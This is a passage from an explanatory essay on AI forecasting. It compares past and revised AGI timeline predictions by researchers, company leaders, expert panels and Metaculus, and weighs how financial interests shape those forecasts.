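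Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a stronger forecast in *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 discussion on LessWrong. He gave a median of four years, or late 2027, for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely in 2023. Cotra gave 13 years, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave 40. LLMs can now complete some software tasks that take a person a week, but they are still unreliable at work that requires judgement, so Kokotajlo will be right only if they improve very quickly in the next year.

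Amodei's later predictions were bolder. According to Fortune (2026), he said at Davos in January 2026 that AI would take over everything software developers do within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. The first deadline is next month and looks too early. At Google DeepMind, for example, most code changes still needed human help in October. The second prediction looks more likely to come true than it did in January, at least for mathematics, though an equally important result in biology or chemistry would be a stricter test.

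Expert panels have tended to err in the other direction. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) by 2040. AIgazine gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. AI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, less than a year after the study came out. Few of the experts can have expected it that soon, although an event with a 20% chance is not a great surprise.

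The institute's 2026 panel made a smaller mistake of the same kind. Its median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In these examples, the sceptics were mostly wrong about what LLMs would be unable to do, and the enthusiasts were mostly wrong about how soon LLMs would replace people at work. These are different questions, so one side's errors don't show that the other was right.

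### Who has changed their mind

Patel's views have shifted more than most. In June 2025, he argued that AGI was not right around the corner and called continual learning a "huge bottleneck". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that there would be little point in training LLMs on one skill after another if they were close to learning as people do.

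In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. The new forecast and his old criticism can both be right, because an LLM that matches the best AI researchers might work out how to build a system that learns continually.

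Erdil still expects a longer wait, but his estimate is now much earlier than it was. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His 2023 estimate for remote jobs implied a date of about 2063. The two questions differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 23-year gap.

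In 2023 Ilya Sutskever told Patel that the existing paradigm would go very far. But by November 2025 he was saying that the age of scaling, which he dated from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to a new age of research, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against his claim about generalization, unless developers had trained the models on many similar games.

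Demis Hassabis has held a middle position. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. He has also described Google DeepMind's effort as about half scaling and half innovation. A missing "big idea" could be a new way for LLMs to store memories or a replacement for LLMs, and only a replacement would prove LeCun right.

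*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a set of well-known forecasters. They generally moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These changes are not fully independent, because forecasters who read the same news and one another's posts tend to move together. Ten such changes may reflect only one or two pieces of evidence.

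### Financial interest and selection

Many of the people quoted here stand to gain from being believed. The 2025 report in Fortune observed that predictions that AGI is near help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. The RAND report adds that this spending isn't independent confirmation of them, because the companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, whatever its leaders believe about AGI.

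The sceptics have money at stake too. LeCun's AMI Labs raised over $1 billion with no plans for revenue, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time he announced the new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Academics usually have less money at stake, but few can afford to train the largest models, so they would have little to contribute if only scale mattered.

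Forecasting sites avoid some of these problems but have others. The median date for AGI on Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. It also criticises the site's definition of AGI, which a system could meet without being able to pursue long projects or produce new scientific ideas. Those are two of the abilities that sceptics most doubt LLMs will acquire.

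Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hassabis runs one of the companies that benefit most from scaling, but still gives even odds that something important is missing. LeCun now accepts that LLMs are suited to coding and mathematics, although his new company depends on their weaknesses.
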